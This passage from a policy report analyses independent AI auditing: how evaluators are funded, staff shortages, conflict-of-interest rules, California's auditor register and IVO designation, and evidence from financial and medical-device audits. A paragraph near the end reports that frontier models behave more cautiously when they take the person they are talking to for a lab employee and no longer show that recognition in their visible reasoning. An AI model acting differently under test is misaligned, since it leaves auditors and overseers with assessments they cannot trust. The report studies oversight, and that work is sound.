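| Philanthropy | Donors | The evaluator offers and the developer accepts | Access still depends on the developer |
| State assignment | The developer or the state | Public officials | Officials may choose badly or for political reasons |

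Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who sees a risk of repeating what happened with bond ratings, shares Anthropic's wish for companies and governments to pool money for evaluators. A pool breaks the link between a particular report and a particular payment. But d hardly changes if each developer can still pick its evaluator and the fund pays the bill. The fund also has to choose the evaluator, or at least stop developers from vetoing one.

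A developer unhappy with the evaluators can also stop contributing to a voluntary pool. A levy solves this problem. At 0.01 per cent of revenue, it would raise $2 million a year from a developer with $20 billion in revenue, enough for a fairly thorough audit. A developer with $600 million in revenue would pay only $60,000, so the largest companies would have to subsidise audits of smaller ones.

California's expert panel has suggested a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing project. This would make audits more expensive without making auditors more independent. It would also encourage developers to buy cheaper audits, while a charge on revenue would not.

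Insurers have more reason than most evaluators to want to find problems, since they pay when something goes wrong. But they have no financial stake in losses above the policy limit. An insurer that covers up to $100 million of damage loses the same amount whether an attack causes $200 million or $20 billion of harm. An insurer might also keep its findings to itself because they help it set prices, and it could be lenient with a developer whose business it wants to win from another insurer.

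Philanthropy lets an evaluator turn down developers' money, and it suits research that no customer would buy. But it makes the evaluator dependent on donors, who can lose interest or have investments in AI companies. Donations are also an unreliable way to fund legally required audits, because a developer that must have an audit every year can't wait for a foundation to renew a grant.

Having the state assign auditors most directly addresses their fear of not being invited back. California's panel, whose four members include Hadfield, recommended that the state consider this. But an auditor hoping for more assignments may still hesitate to contradict officials who have promised voters that a local AI company is safe. Selecting auditors at random from a list of qualified candidates, as in Gujarat, would make it harder for officials to reward friendly auditors.

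## Are there enough evaluators to carry out a mandate?

A regulator can assign evaluators at random only if it has several qualified ones to choose from. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) reports that even supporters of mandatory audits worry about finding staff. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law professor whose courses teach some of the skills auditors need, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an impossible one.

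Whether there is a shortage of auditors depends on what a law requires them to judge. Many accountants already know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures, which is most of an auditor's job in Illinois. But very few people can judge whether a developer's safeguards against a rogue AI agent are good enough.

### Who could do the work

Specialist nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research know the most about how frontier models fail. They can test for dangerous abilities and find gaps in a company's monitoring. The Malackowskis point out in The Korea Times that these groups have less experience with formal compliance audits. METR comes fairly close to such an audit when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports, since it judges the company's written claims. But an Illinois auditor must also find out whether senior safety staff have real authority, which takes different skills.

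Nonprofits have recently become much better funded. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. In all of 2024, METR received $13.6 million in contributions and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The commitments aren't fully comparable with the 2024 contributions, because donors may pay the $71 million over several years, but they would cover METR's 2024 spending more than eight times.

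METR's staff grew much more slowly, from 20 in March 2024 to around 35 in 2026. Pay may be part of the reason. The most METR itself paid anyone in 2024 was about $244,000, and a large AI developer could easily offer more.

Venture capitalists are funding a different kind of evaluator. Vals AI builds benchmarks, standard sets of scored tasks, that measure how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 this year. Krishnan (2026), who runs Vals AI, announced in *Series A* that the company had raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation and that its revenue was eight times its total for 2025.

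OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited Vals AI's results in published documents about their models. METR has worked with the same number of developers on risk assessments, but a benchmark score usually requires little more than the ability to query a model. Vals AI has begun to work on cyber risk and on AI that speeds up AI research. Under a mandate, it could supply useful measurements, but it would need different staff to judge a developer's safety programme.

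Security testers are in a similar position. Gray Swan also raised $40 million. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that 11 recent system cards for frontier models name the company as a security evaluator. Gray Swan could test whether a safeguard holds, but someone else would have to check who decided to release the model and why.

Large accounting and consulting firms have the people and the auditing experience, as Europe's platform audits showed. The Malackowskis expect these firms to hire technical staff fairly easily, but to find it harder to combine technical expertise with formal auditing methods. Accenture plans to gain that expertise by buying Faculty, which would add over 400 AI specialists, according to eWEEK's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). That is more than ten times METR's staff, but only some of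 them are likely to be evaluators, because Faculty also builds AI systems for customers such as Britain's National Health Service.

Certification bodies check products against technical standards. The British Standards Institution, for example, tests algorithms, models and datasets, and uses an international standard to measure bias, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Testing against standards makes results easier to repeat and compare, but it is less useful for frontier risks, many of which have no agreed test.

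Several suppliers working together could cover more of the job than any one of them. Brundage and colleagues recommend consortia and subcontracting where one organisation lacks the necessary range of skills. An accounting firm might lead an Illinois audit and hire METR or Gray Swan for the technical parts. This would free specialists from checking paperwork, but every accounting firm would be competing for the same few specialists.

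### Whom conflict rules would exclude

Accenture would be an awkward choice to audit Anthropic. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers were to use Anthropic's coding tool, which Anthropic called its largest deployment. The two companies also have a joint business group that helps other companies adopt Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays Faculty directly for evaluation work. It isn't clear whether a commercial partnership counts as the kind of financial interest Illinois bans. If it does, other consultancies with similar deals would have the same problem.

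The Illinois rule also doesn't clearly cover shared investors. A venture capital firm may own part of an evaluator and part of a developer, even though neither company has a stake in the other.

METR should pass a financial test more easily. It refuses developers' money and can't accept donations from their employees. Its donors include foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. The main unresolved issue is the free model credits it receives from developers.

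A rule against research ties would be far more restrictive. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a strict version could bar it from auditing any of the five. Brundage and colleagues propose a milder measure, a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors. This would reduce the temptation to go easy on a former or future employer, but it would also make auditors wait to hire the people who know most about how developers train their models.

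### Britain's assurance industry

The UK's AI assurance industry is much larger than the size of METR or Apollo would suggest. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a survey by the UK's technology department (DSIT), estimated that 524 firms with 12,572 employees sold AI assurance services and added £1.01 billion a year to the economy.

Few of the 524 firms could audit a frontier developer. They include 225 AI developers and 33 companies that mainly use AI. Only 84 specialise in assurance, up from 17 in a 2023 study, though some of the increase may come from different ways of counting. Most of these specialists are small, and their main customers are in finance and the life sciences. The industry sells a lot of advice, training and software.

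In 2025 the UK government reported that these firms struggled to find employees with the right mix of skills, which could include machine learning, law and AI governance. Mandatory audits of hiring tools or medical software could draw on this workforce. Mandatory audits of frontier models could use it to check documents and internal controls, but would still need people who have worked with such models.

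### An illustration with eight developers

This rough workload estimate assumes that a mandate covers eight developers. Each has a yearly audit by 12 people for three months, and four reviews of new releases by six people for one month each. The team sizes are assumptions, as no law sets them.

Yearly audit: 12 × 3 = 36 person-months

Release reviews: 4 × 6 × 1 = 24 person-months

Total: 8 × (36 + 24) = 480 person-months, or 40 person-years

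METR and Apollo together have about 50 to 55 employees, including non-technical staff. Evaluators need time to train, develop methods and take holidays. If they spend two-thirds of their time on audits, 40 person-years of audit work would require 60 people.

The work would be affordable. METR spent about $400,000 per employee in 2024, assuming it had 20 staff all year. At that rate, 40 person-years would cost around $16 million, or $2 million per developer. The commitments METR raised in six months would pay for more than four years of this work.

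Current engagements are much smaller. METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI used two people for three weeks, and eight pilots of that size would take less than one person-year. A law that accepted such short, narrow reviews could start tomorrow with the existing evaluators. More demanding schemes need far more people:

| Scheme for eight developers | Person-years needed each year |
|---|---|
| Yearly audits and four release reviews | 40 |
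| Yearly audits and three risk evaluations, each by six people for two months | 48 |
| Yearly audits and six embedded evaluators at each developer | 72 |
| Yearly audits, release reviews and six embedded evaluators at each developer | 88 |

The second scheme follows the timetable of a Massachusetts bill. According to Irwin, the bill would require compliance audits every year and catastrophic risk evaluations about every four months. Lawmakers were still negotiating the final text in November. The embedded teams are the same size as METR's at Anthropic.

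Timing can also create a shortage. The eight yearly audits would need 96 people at once if they all took place in the same three months, but only 24 if two took place each quarter.

### Which limit comes first

Specialists are likely to run out before general auditors do. Suppose each yearly audit needs two people who can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, each release review needs one, and this work takes 10 person-months a year per developer. Eight developers would then need 80 person-months. If independent evaluators employ ten such specialists, and each can spend half the year on audits, they supply 60 person-months, enough for six developers. Hiring more general auditors would not make up the shortfall for the other two.

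The same problem could arise in several fields at once. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports the view of Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and that any role without one will go unchecked. This standard is rather strict, since an auditor can often find a mistake without being able to do the developer's job. But it is a good reason to consider which skills evaluators have as well as how many evaluators there are.

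Conflict-of-interest rules make the shortage of specialists worse. Suppose nine of the ten biological weapons specialists belong to groups that can't audit four of the eight developers because the groups have worked with those developers before. The tenth specialist has six person-months available, which isn't enough to audit even one of those four. The other nine can audit the remaining four developers and have time to spare. The number of developers that get a full audit falls from six to four, and the four that don't get one probably have the most advanced models, because those companies have used outside evaluators the most.

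### The shortage of medical device inspectors

The European Union has already introduced a mandate that it had too few inspectors to carry out. In 2017 it adopted the Medical Device Regulation, which tightened the rules for products such as pacemakers and hip implants. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check devices. Notified bodies approved under the old rules had to apply again.

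The first notified body, an organization that certifies medical devices, qualified under the EU's Medical Device Regulation in January 2019, and by January 2023 there were only 36. The European Commission reported that manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022, while notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU feared that hospitals would lose devices they needed, so in 2023 it extended the deadline for certifying existing devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

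An AI mandate would cover perhaps eight companies, compared with thousands of device manufacturers, so the backlog should be easier to manage. But nobody has the decades of experience with frontier AI that notified bodies had with medical devices. A device can't be sold without a certificate, whereas the Illinois law lets developers release a model before it is audited. A shortage of evaluators under that law would be more likely to lead to late or superficial audits, which the public might not notice.

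### Higher fees for everyone else

A mandate can also affect organisations that it doesn't cover. In 2002, the United States passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which required much more audit work at publicly traded companies. *Regulatory Spillovers in Common Audit Markets* (Duguay, Minnis and Sutherland, 2020) found that audit fees also rose for organisations the act didn't cover, which had to compete for the same auditors.

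The effect could be stronger in AI because there are so few evaluators. A small developer that wanted a voluntary audit might have to pay more or wait. Evaluators might also have less time for unplanned work. METR was able to send people to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but an evaluator whose staff are fully booked with mandatory audits might have to decline the next investigation.

### Would a mandate create its own supply?

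Supporters of mandates can reply that more people will train as evaluators once a mandate creates jobs for them. Some evidence supports this. New York's small market for bias audits attracted 11 firms, the big accounting firms took on Europe's platform audits, and the number of notified bodies for medical devices had risen to around 50 by 2025. CNBC reports that Andrew Freedman of Fathom expects an "influx of capital" into AI evaluation, and the money raised in August suggests he is right.

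But the device inspectors arrived years after the original deadline. How much money helps also depends on where the new evaluators come from. An expert who leaves a developer for an audit firm adds to outside scrutiny, even if a cooling-off period delays the benefit, while one who leaves the UK's AI Security Institute mostly moves the shortage from the private sector to government.

New firms may also do poor work. The UK government's roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. New firms would also have to protect developers' secrets. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key for using public models in the first and probed METR's public systems in the second. METR believes they did not get any sensitive information, but attackers might get some from a start-up with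 weaker defences.

### Phased start dates

Lead time before a mandate helps only if evaluators use it to hire and train. Illinois allowed almost 18 months between the signing of its law and the start of the audit requirement. That is probably enough for compliance audits led by accounting firms, but it would be tight for a law that required specialists to judge whether every developer's safeguards are adequate.

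Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin that they were writing a bill with a more explicit transition, in which the government would do some of the work while private capacity grew. This approach would work better in Britain than in the United States, because UK AISI is much larger than US CAISI.

Under the FRONTIER Act, one small licensed verifier with room for a single client could be enough to start the compliance period for every large developer. A better trigger would depend on the verifiers' total capacity, including specialists, relative to the number of developers they have to cover. Congress could also begin with the two or three developers that have the most capable models and add the others later.

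Fewer, broader assessments, like METR's four-company report, would also reduce the number of staff needed. If yearly audits of whole companies replaced the release reviews in the illustration, the workload would fall from 40 person-years to 24. But a company could release a dangerous model just after an audit and have no outside check for most of a year.

### What software can take over

Automated testing could fill some of that gap. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures where they can, and to monitor systems continuously for changes that would make earlier conclusions outdated. If software halved the work in release reviews, the total in the illustration would fall from 40 person-years to 32. Automation would help less with the yearly audits, because software can't replace private conversations with employees. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless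 to auditors as none, and that auditors need access to people above all.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who they thought they were talking to, even when the task stayed the same. They tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length with people they took for AI lab employees. The effects were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning that they have recognised someone. An automated test that always looks like a test could therefore overrate a model thousands of times a day. Experienced people still have to design the tests and investigate odd results, and they are likely to be among the scarce specialists.

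## What do registration and accreditation change?

Formal credentials can help a developer or regulator tell which evaluators are competent and independent. The four main forms differ in whom they exclude and in what an auditor loses by breaking the rules.

| Credential | Who is kept out | What being struck off means |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Almost nobody, since applicants mainly supply information and pay a fee | The auditor must stop work if registration is compulsory |
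| Certification | Those that don't meet a published standard | The auditor loses the certificate but can usually carry on |
| Accreditation | Auditors or certifiers that can't convince an authorised body of their competence and independence | The auditor loses the recognition and any work that depends on it |
| Licensing | Anyone who can't show competence in advance | The auditor must stop work |

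California has adopted two of these ideas in separate laws. One will create a compulsory register with almost no checks in advance. The other will create an optional state designation, similar to accreditation, that requires an assessment of expertise.

### California's register

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 into law on 9 September 2026. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, California is the first American state to regulate who may carry out AI audits.

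AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors in California. From 1 January 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This applies to unpaid audits, so a nonprofit that charges no fees must register too.

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so an outside check on whether Anthropic had followed its framework would almost certainly count. A test of whether a model can write malware probably wouldn't count, and neither would an academic's uninvited search for jailbreaks. METR and Apollo could therefore continue much of their current work without registering.

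To register, an auditor pays a fee and gives the agency its contact details, the laws under which it audits, any certifications it holds, a short description of its services and its standard operating procedure. The agency doesn't have to test the auditor's skills, and its website must say that registration isn't an endorsement.

The stricter rules apply to the audits themselves:

- The people assigned to an audit must together have the skills it requires.
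- The auditor can't have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count.
- The auditor can't evaluate systems or controls that it helped to design or run for the company.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.
- The auditor can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

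The second rule is broader than the Illinois rule, which covers only financial interests. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic might be allowed in Illinois but would be harder to defend in California.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law has no such waiting period. An auditor could start negotiating for a job with the developer within days of finishing the audit. Since developers can pay much more than nonprofits, some auditors may go easy on a company they hope to join.

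The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's own standards. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them and reports back to the agency. This spares accounting firms from following two sets of rules, but a nonprofit specialising in AI must meet new requirements while a large accounting firm can rely on familiar ones.

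The auditor must give the company a report that describes any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. The report is useful to the company's board, but AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting evidence for at least ten years.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency may then investigate. The agency can remove an auditor that broke the rules from the register, after a warning and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law doesn't require routine inspections, so enforcement depends on complaints, as it did under New York City's law on hiring tools. Enforcement should work better than in New York, because the auditor's own staff are the most likely to know about a bad audit, and the law protects them from retaliation.

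### When the register opens

California must open the register by 1 December 2027. AB 1405 gave it until 1 January 2029, but Newsom brought the deadline forward on 18 September in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

The Mondaq summary gives two dates for the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The State of California's order applies the May deadline to SB 813's criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the auditors that will hold the state designation. The December deadline applies to the section of AB 1405 that covers the register, its fees and the system for reporting misconduct.

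The order doesn't change the date on which unregistered audits become illegal. For 13 months, auditors will be able to register but won't have to.

### An optional designation for experts

An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called IVOs "effectively super-auditors" that could judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. Fathom sponsored SB 813. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

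To become an IVO, an auditor must explain its methods and show that it has enough technical experts. When the state sets its criteria, it must also consider applicants' independence from the companies they assess and how they manage conflicts of interest. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly defines auditors to include academic institutions and nonprofits. IVOs don't have to carry out compliance audits, so the designation could suit groups that only evaluate models.

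Companies may pay an IVO at market rates but can't make the fee depend on the result. The state must create procedures for suspending or removing IVOs that mislead it or have conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. An auditor that lost the designation could apparently keep doing ordinary audits if it remained on the register.

Independence will be difficult to judge. METR used free credits from OpenAI, for example, though a single gift like this shouldn't disqualify an evaluator. The bigger worry is that METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as the one involved in the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A model with the same flaws may miss them in the transcripts.

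The state must also consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. A strict reading of this test could exclude embedded evaluators such as METR's team at Anthropic. Yet Newsom, in his order, asked for advice on requiring large developers to embed IVOs. The criteria due in May 2027 will have to distinguish evaluators that only use a company's equipment from those that depend on its goodwill.

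### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an IVO. Its main incentive is that if someone sues a company over harm caused by AI, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

That is a modest benefit, because courts can often consider evidence that a company took care anyway, and the law doesn't specify how much weight to give an audit. Mondaq's summary suggests that a court might treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but it also describes the meaning of the phrase as unclear.

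An audit could also hurt a company. If an auditor warned a developer that its agents could get around a security control and the developer ignored the warning, a victim of a later attack could use the report to show that the developer knew of the danger. A company that expects good results, or intends to fix what the auditor finds, therefore has more to gain from an audit than one that plans to change nothing.

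The incentive also does little to favor IVOs. As worded, it depends on which standard the auditor followed, not on whether the auditor was an IVO. If an ordinary registered auditor can use the same standard for less, a developer concerned only with its legal position has little reason to pay for an IVO.

The IVO designation may be more useful outside California. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors with "demonstrated competence", but it has no register or licence through which auditors can prove it. A developer could point to an auditor's IVO status as evidence, although Illinois wouldn't have to accept it.

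### What California's experts recommended

Newsom's order also asked the Government Operations Agency to work with national experts on possible changes to the law. They considered independent checks of companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. They also considered a way to shut down dangerous models, with an IVO regularly testing that the shutdown works.

California released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. It recommends independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). California would set the baseline safety standards, which Illinois leaves to developers.

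The report also proposes turning the IVO designation into a licence. The state could revoke the licence of any auditor that wasn't independent or competent enough, CalMatters reported. Mandatory testing would give developers a reason to hire IVOs, and an IVO that lost its licence would lose that work. The panel's ideas of state-assigned evaluations and a surcharge on auditors' fees come from the same report.

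These recommendations have no legal force. Legislators could introduce bills starting on 7 December 2026. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention licensing auditors in the statement CalMatters quoted.

The report deals only with catastrophic risks, but it argues that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to evaluate other risks, such as discrimination or harm to children's mental health. Shared rules on conflicts of interest could carry over fairly easily, but the expertise would not, because someone who can judge a model's knowledge of pathogens may know nothing about child psychology.

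### International certificates

A company can already get a certificate for how it manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control its AI. Anthropic announced that it had obtained this certificate in January 2025.

A certifier might check that a company assesses the risks of each new system, names someone to manage them and reviews whether its controls work. The certifier doesn't have to find out for itself whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a company has procedures but much weaker evidence that its models are safe.

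ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out the competence and procedures that certifiers need to audit against ISO/IEC 42001. A national accreditation body can check a certifier against this standard, and the certifier then checks the AI company. Without accreditation, buyers would have trouble telling a careful certifier from one that certifies any company that pays.

SB 813 directs California to avoid duplication where practicable, including by accepting audits done for similar requirements. Mondaq's summary gives ISO/IEC 42001 as an example but warns that a company would first have to identify what its existing audit left out.

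The UK government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance proposed bringing together industry and professional bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who do assurance work, which could later support professional certification. The government also promised £11 million for research into new assurance methods. Because the code would be voluntary, an evaluator could ignore it and keep working. The approach is therefore unlikely to drive anyone out, but it also won't stop bad auditors.

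### Notified bodies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies, the kind of state-approved certifier that was in short supply for medical devices. Relatively few AI systems need one:

- Providers of high-risk biometric systems, such as facial recognition, generally need one unless they fully apply the relevant EU standards, in which case they can assess themselves.
- AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, needs one if the rules for that product require an outside check.
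- Most other high-risk systems, including hiring tools, can rely on the provider's own assessment.
- General-purpose models don't need one.

A hiring tool that needs an independent audit in New York City can go on sale in Europe after only its maker has checked it. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The delay gives certifiers more time to prepare, but it won't bring more evaluators into frontier developers, because the certification requirement doesn't cover their models.

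### Who would join and who would drop out

A credential can help an evaluator win customers who can't judge its work themselves. A hospital choosing between two unfamiliar audit firms might reasonably prefer the one that a public body has checked. This gives good firms more reason to enter the market, since they don't have to spend years building a reputation before anyone will hire them.

Some auditors want these rules. BABL AI, one of the busiest firms in New York's bias audit market, strongly backed an early version of California's register (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). An established firm can gain from rules that deter less serious competitors. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, opposed a later version.

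The cost of getting and keeping a credential falls most heavily on small evaluators. Suppose accreditation costs $50,000 a year in fees, paperwork and staff time. A firm that does 50 audits a year at $500,000 each would spend 0.2 per cent of its revenue on it. A nonprofit that does one such audit a year would spend 10 per cent, and a university team paid $40,000 for a narrow study would lose money. These figures are illustrative, but any fixed cost would take a larger share of a smaller evaluator's revenue.

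Requirements can also favour the wrong kind of experience. A regulator that requires five years of formal audits would admit an accounting firm that has never tested a frontier model, but might exclude a group that has found serious flaws in several. SB 813 reduces this risk by making expertise in AI risks a consideration, but it also requires the state to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. How much weight each kind of experience gets will depend on how the agency writes the criteria.

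Accrediting people for particular tasks is one way to keep smaller groups involved. A university biologist could qualify to assess biological risks without showing that she can audit a company's finances or cybersecurity. An accredited firm could then hire her for that part of an audit and take responsibility for the rest.

Public or pooled money could help cover the cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body that would provide both accreditation and funding. This would suit nonprofits that don't want to take developers' money. But an evaluator in a dispute with the clearinghouse could lose both its credential and its income, so accreditation and funding decisions would need separate staff and a way to appeal.

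### Did inspections improve financial audits?

The United States has tested a much stronger system in financial auditing. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the board, which inspects their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least every three years.

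Some of the best evidence comes from outside the United States, where several governments stopped the board from inspecting local auditors. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls.

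The comparison is useful because governments decided which auditors could be inspected. If auditors had decided, the careful ones might have been more willing to let inspectors in. But the countries may have differed in other ways, and more warnings aren't necessarily more accurate warnings. The results fit well with the Gujarat experiment, in which pollution auditors became more honest under a set of changes that included random re-checks.

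Stricter oversight also reduced the number of auditors. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small firms left the market between 2001 and 2008. The firms that left had generally done worse work than those that stayed, and their clients' new auditors were more likely than the old ones to issue warnings, so these exits probably improved audit quality.

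AI might not follow the same pattern. The small accounting firms that left were easy to replace because larger firms did the same work. In frontier AI, small groups such as METR, Apollo and SecureBio have much of the relevant expertise. If heavy paperwork drove them out, the remaining auditors could be larger and better organised but less able to find a dangerous flaw.

### A standards board for AI audits

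*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI needs a permanent body to develop and update audit methods. It argues that fixed standards can do active harm, because competing documents multiply and soon go out of date. Its example is ChatGPT, which gained a new underlying model and the ability to work with images within about a year. An audit designed for the first version would have missed much of what the later one could do.

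The board would also look beyond finished models. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company collects data, trains its models, monitors them after release and governs itself. They also want audits of safety culture, as in aviation, where assessors ask employees how important safety is to their work. An engineer may report problems that tests of the model would miss, such as managers ignoring warnings.

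Such a board could help in states like Illinois, where the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards but the field has hardly any. California's SB 813 partly addresses this problem by requiring the state to review its criteria regularly and to set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology, but they also have an interest in easy audits. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that industry has captured standards and regulators in other fields.

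If the board rewrites its methods every six months, results from different years will be hard to compare, and small evaluators will struggle to keep up. It could instead keep its rules on independence, evidence and reporting stable, and update only the technical tests.

To reproduce what the PCAOB does, an AI board would need to inspect auditors as well as set standards, because the evidence on financial audits is about inspection. It would need the power to read an auditor's files, repeat some of its tests and withdraw its licence. Suppose a mandate covers eight developers, each audited once a year, and the board re-checks two of those audits at random. Each audit then has a 25 per cent chance of being re-checked. If a re-check always found a hidden finding, and losing its licence would cost the auditor $12 million of business, hiding a serious finding would carry an expected loss of $3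 million. That is more than the $2 million that honest reporting cost in the earlier payment example.

With so few audits, the board could cover a much larger share of the market than financial inspectors do, but finding inspectors would be harder. Fully repeating two yearly audits of the size assumed earlier would take six person-years, and many of the people able to do it already work for the evaluators they would be inspecting. The board could save time by checking only the conclusions that matter most, such as whether a safeguard stopped a model from helping with a biological weapon.

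## Do mandates improve coverage or quality?

A fair test would need two groups of similar developers, one that must have audits and one that may refuse them. Researchers would count the serious problems that auditors found in each group and how many of them the companies fixed. A second team would also have to re-examine both groups to find what the auditors had missed, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they re-checked factories' readings.

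Nobody can run this test on frontier AI yet. Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, and the law will then apply to every developer above its thresholds at once. Developers below the thresholds will have less revenue or less powerful models, so they would make a poor comparison group. Comparing the same developers before and after 2028 would also be unreliable, because they will have replaced their models several times. If auditors found 10 serious problems in 2027 and 15 in 2028, the audits might have improved or the models might have got worse.

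There are also too few AI companies to run a similar experiment reliably. The Gujarat experiment covered 473 factories, while an AI mandate might cover eight developers. With four in each group, one unusually careless company could decide the result.

Even the Gujarat experiment can't settle whether mandates improve coverage or quality, because every factory in it had to be audited and the experiment compared two ways of running the mandate. The closest thing to a test of having a mandate against having none comes from British company accounts.

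### When Britain made audits optional

Lennox and Pittman studied 5,139 small private UK companies in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (2011). The law required all of them to have their accounts audited in 2003, but a wider exemption for small companies let each one decide from 2004. Lennox summarised the results in ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits* for accountants in Singapore, which was considering a similar change.

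Ending the mandate reduced coverage by 33 per cent in the first year, with 1,699 companies dropping the audit and 3,440 keeping it. *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* (2013), another study of British companies, found that they continued to drop audits over time.

Lennox and Pittman focused mainly on credit ratings. The companies that kept the audit got better ratings in 2004, even after controlling for changes in the economy and in the companies' size and performance. These companies were audited in both years, so lenders had no more assurance about the accounts than before. But lenders now knew that these companies wanted an audit, which they couldn't tell when the law required every company to have one.

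Ratings fell for the companies that dropped the audit. That result is harder to interpret, because lenders had lost the auditor's check on the accounts and had also learned that the companies didn't want to be audited. Either could have lowered the ratings.

Kausar, Shroff and White (2016), in *Real effects of the audit choice*, found that a company borrowed more, invested more and performed better when lenders and investors could see that it had chosen an audit. The effects were stronger for companies that were short of finance, and weaker for those with other ways to reassure lenders. This makes sense if lenders learned something about a company from its choice, because a company that already had its bank's trust would gain little from another sign of good faith.

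Both studies measure how lenders and companies responded to the choice, so they don't show whether voluntary audits found more mistakes. *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* found that riskier companies were more likely to buy a voluntary audit, as were companies that wanted to raise capital. Their lenders had probably asked for one. The choice therefore separates good companies from bad ones less clearly than the simple disclosure model predicts, since in that model the worst companies don't buy an audit.

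### Who bears the loss

According to Lennox's article, the usual economic case for a mandate is that audits are a public good. People who didn't pay for an audit can still benefit from it, so companies that consider only their own interests will buy too few. Lennox argues that this reasoning fails where few outsiders benefit, because shareholders can then decide whether an audit is worth the money.

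That is a good description of a small private company. A bank about to lend it £50,000 can ask for an audit, charge more interest or refuse the loan. If the bank judges badly, it loses its own money.

Frontier AI doesn't meet Lennox's condition, because a dangerous model can hurt people who have never dealt with its developer. Almost everyone benefits if an auditor finds a dangerous flaw before it causes harm, but very few of them would pay for the audit.

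Mandating AI safety audits would also hide less information than Britain's audit mandate did. A lender choosing among thousands of obscure companies learns a lot from whether each one voluntarily bought an audit. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and journalists already report which of them work with METR. The British results apply better to a developer's business customers, who are in a similar position to a lender.

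### Does a legal duty produce minimal audits?

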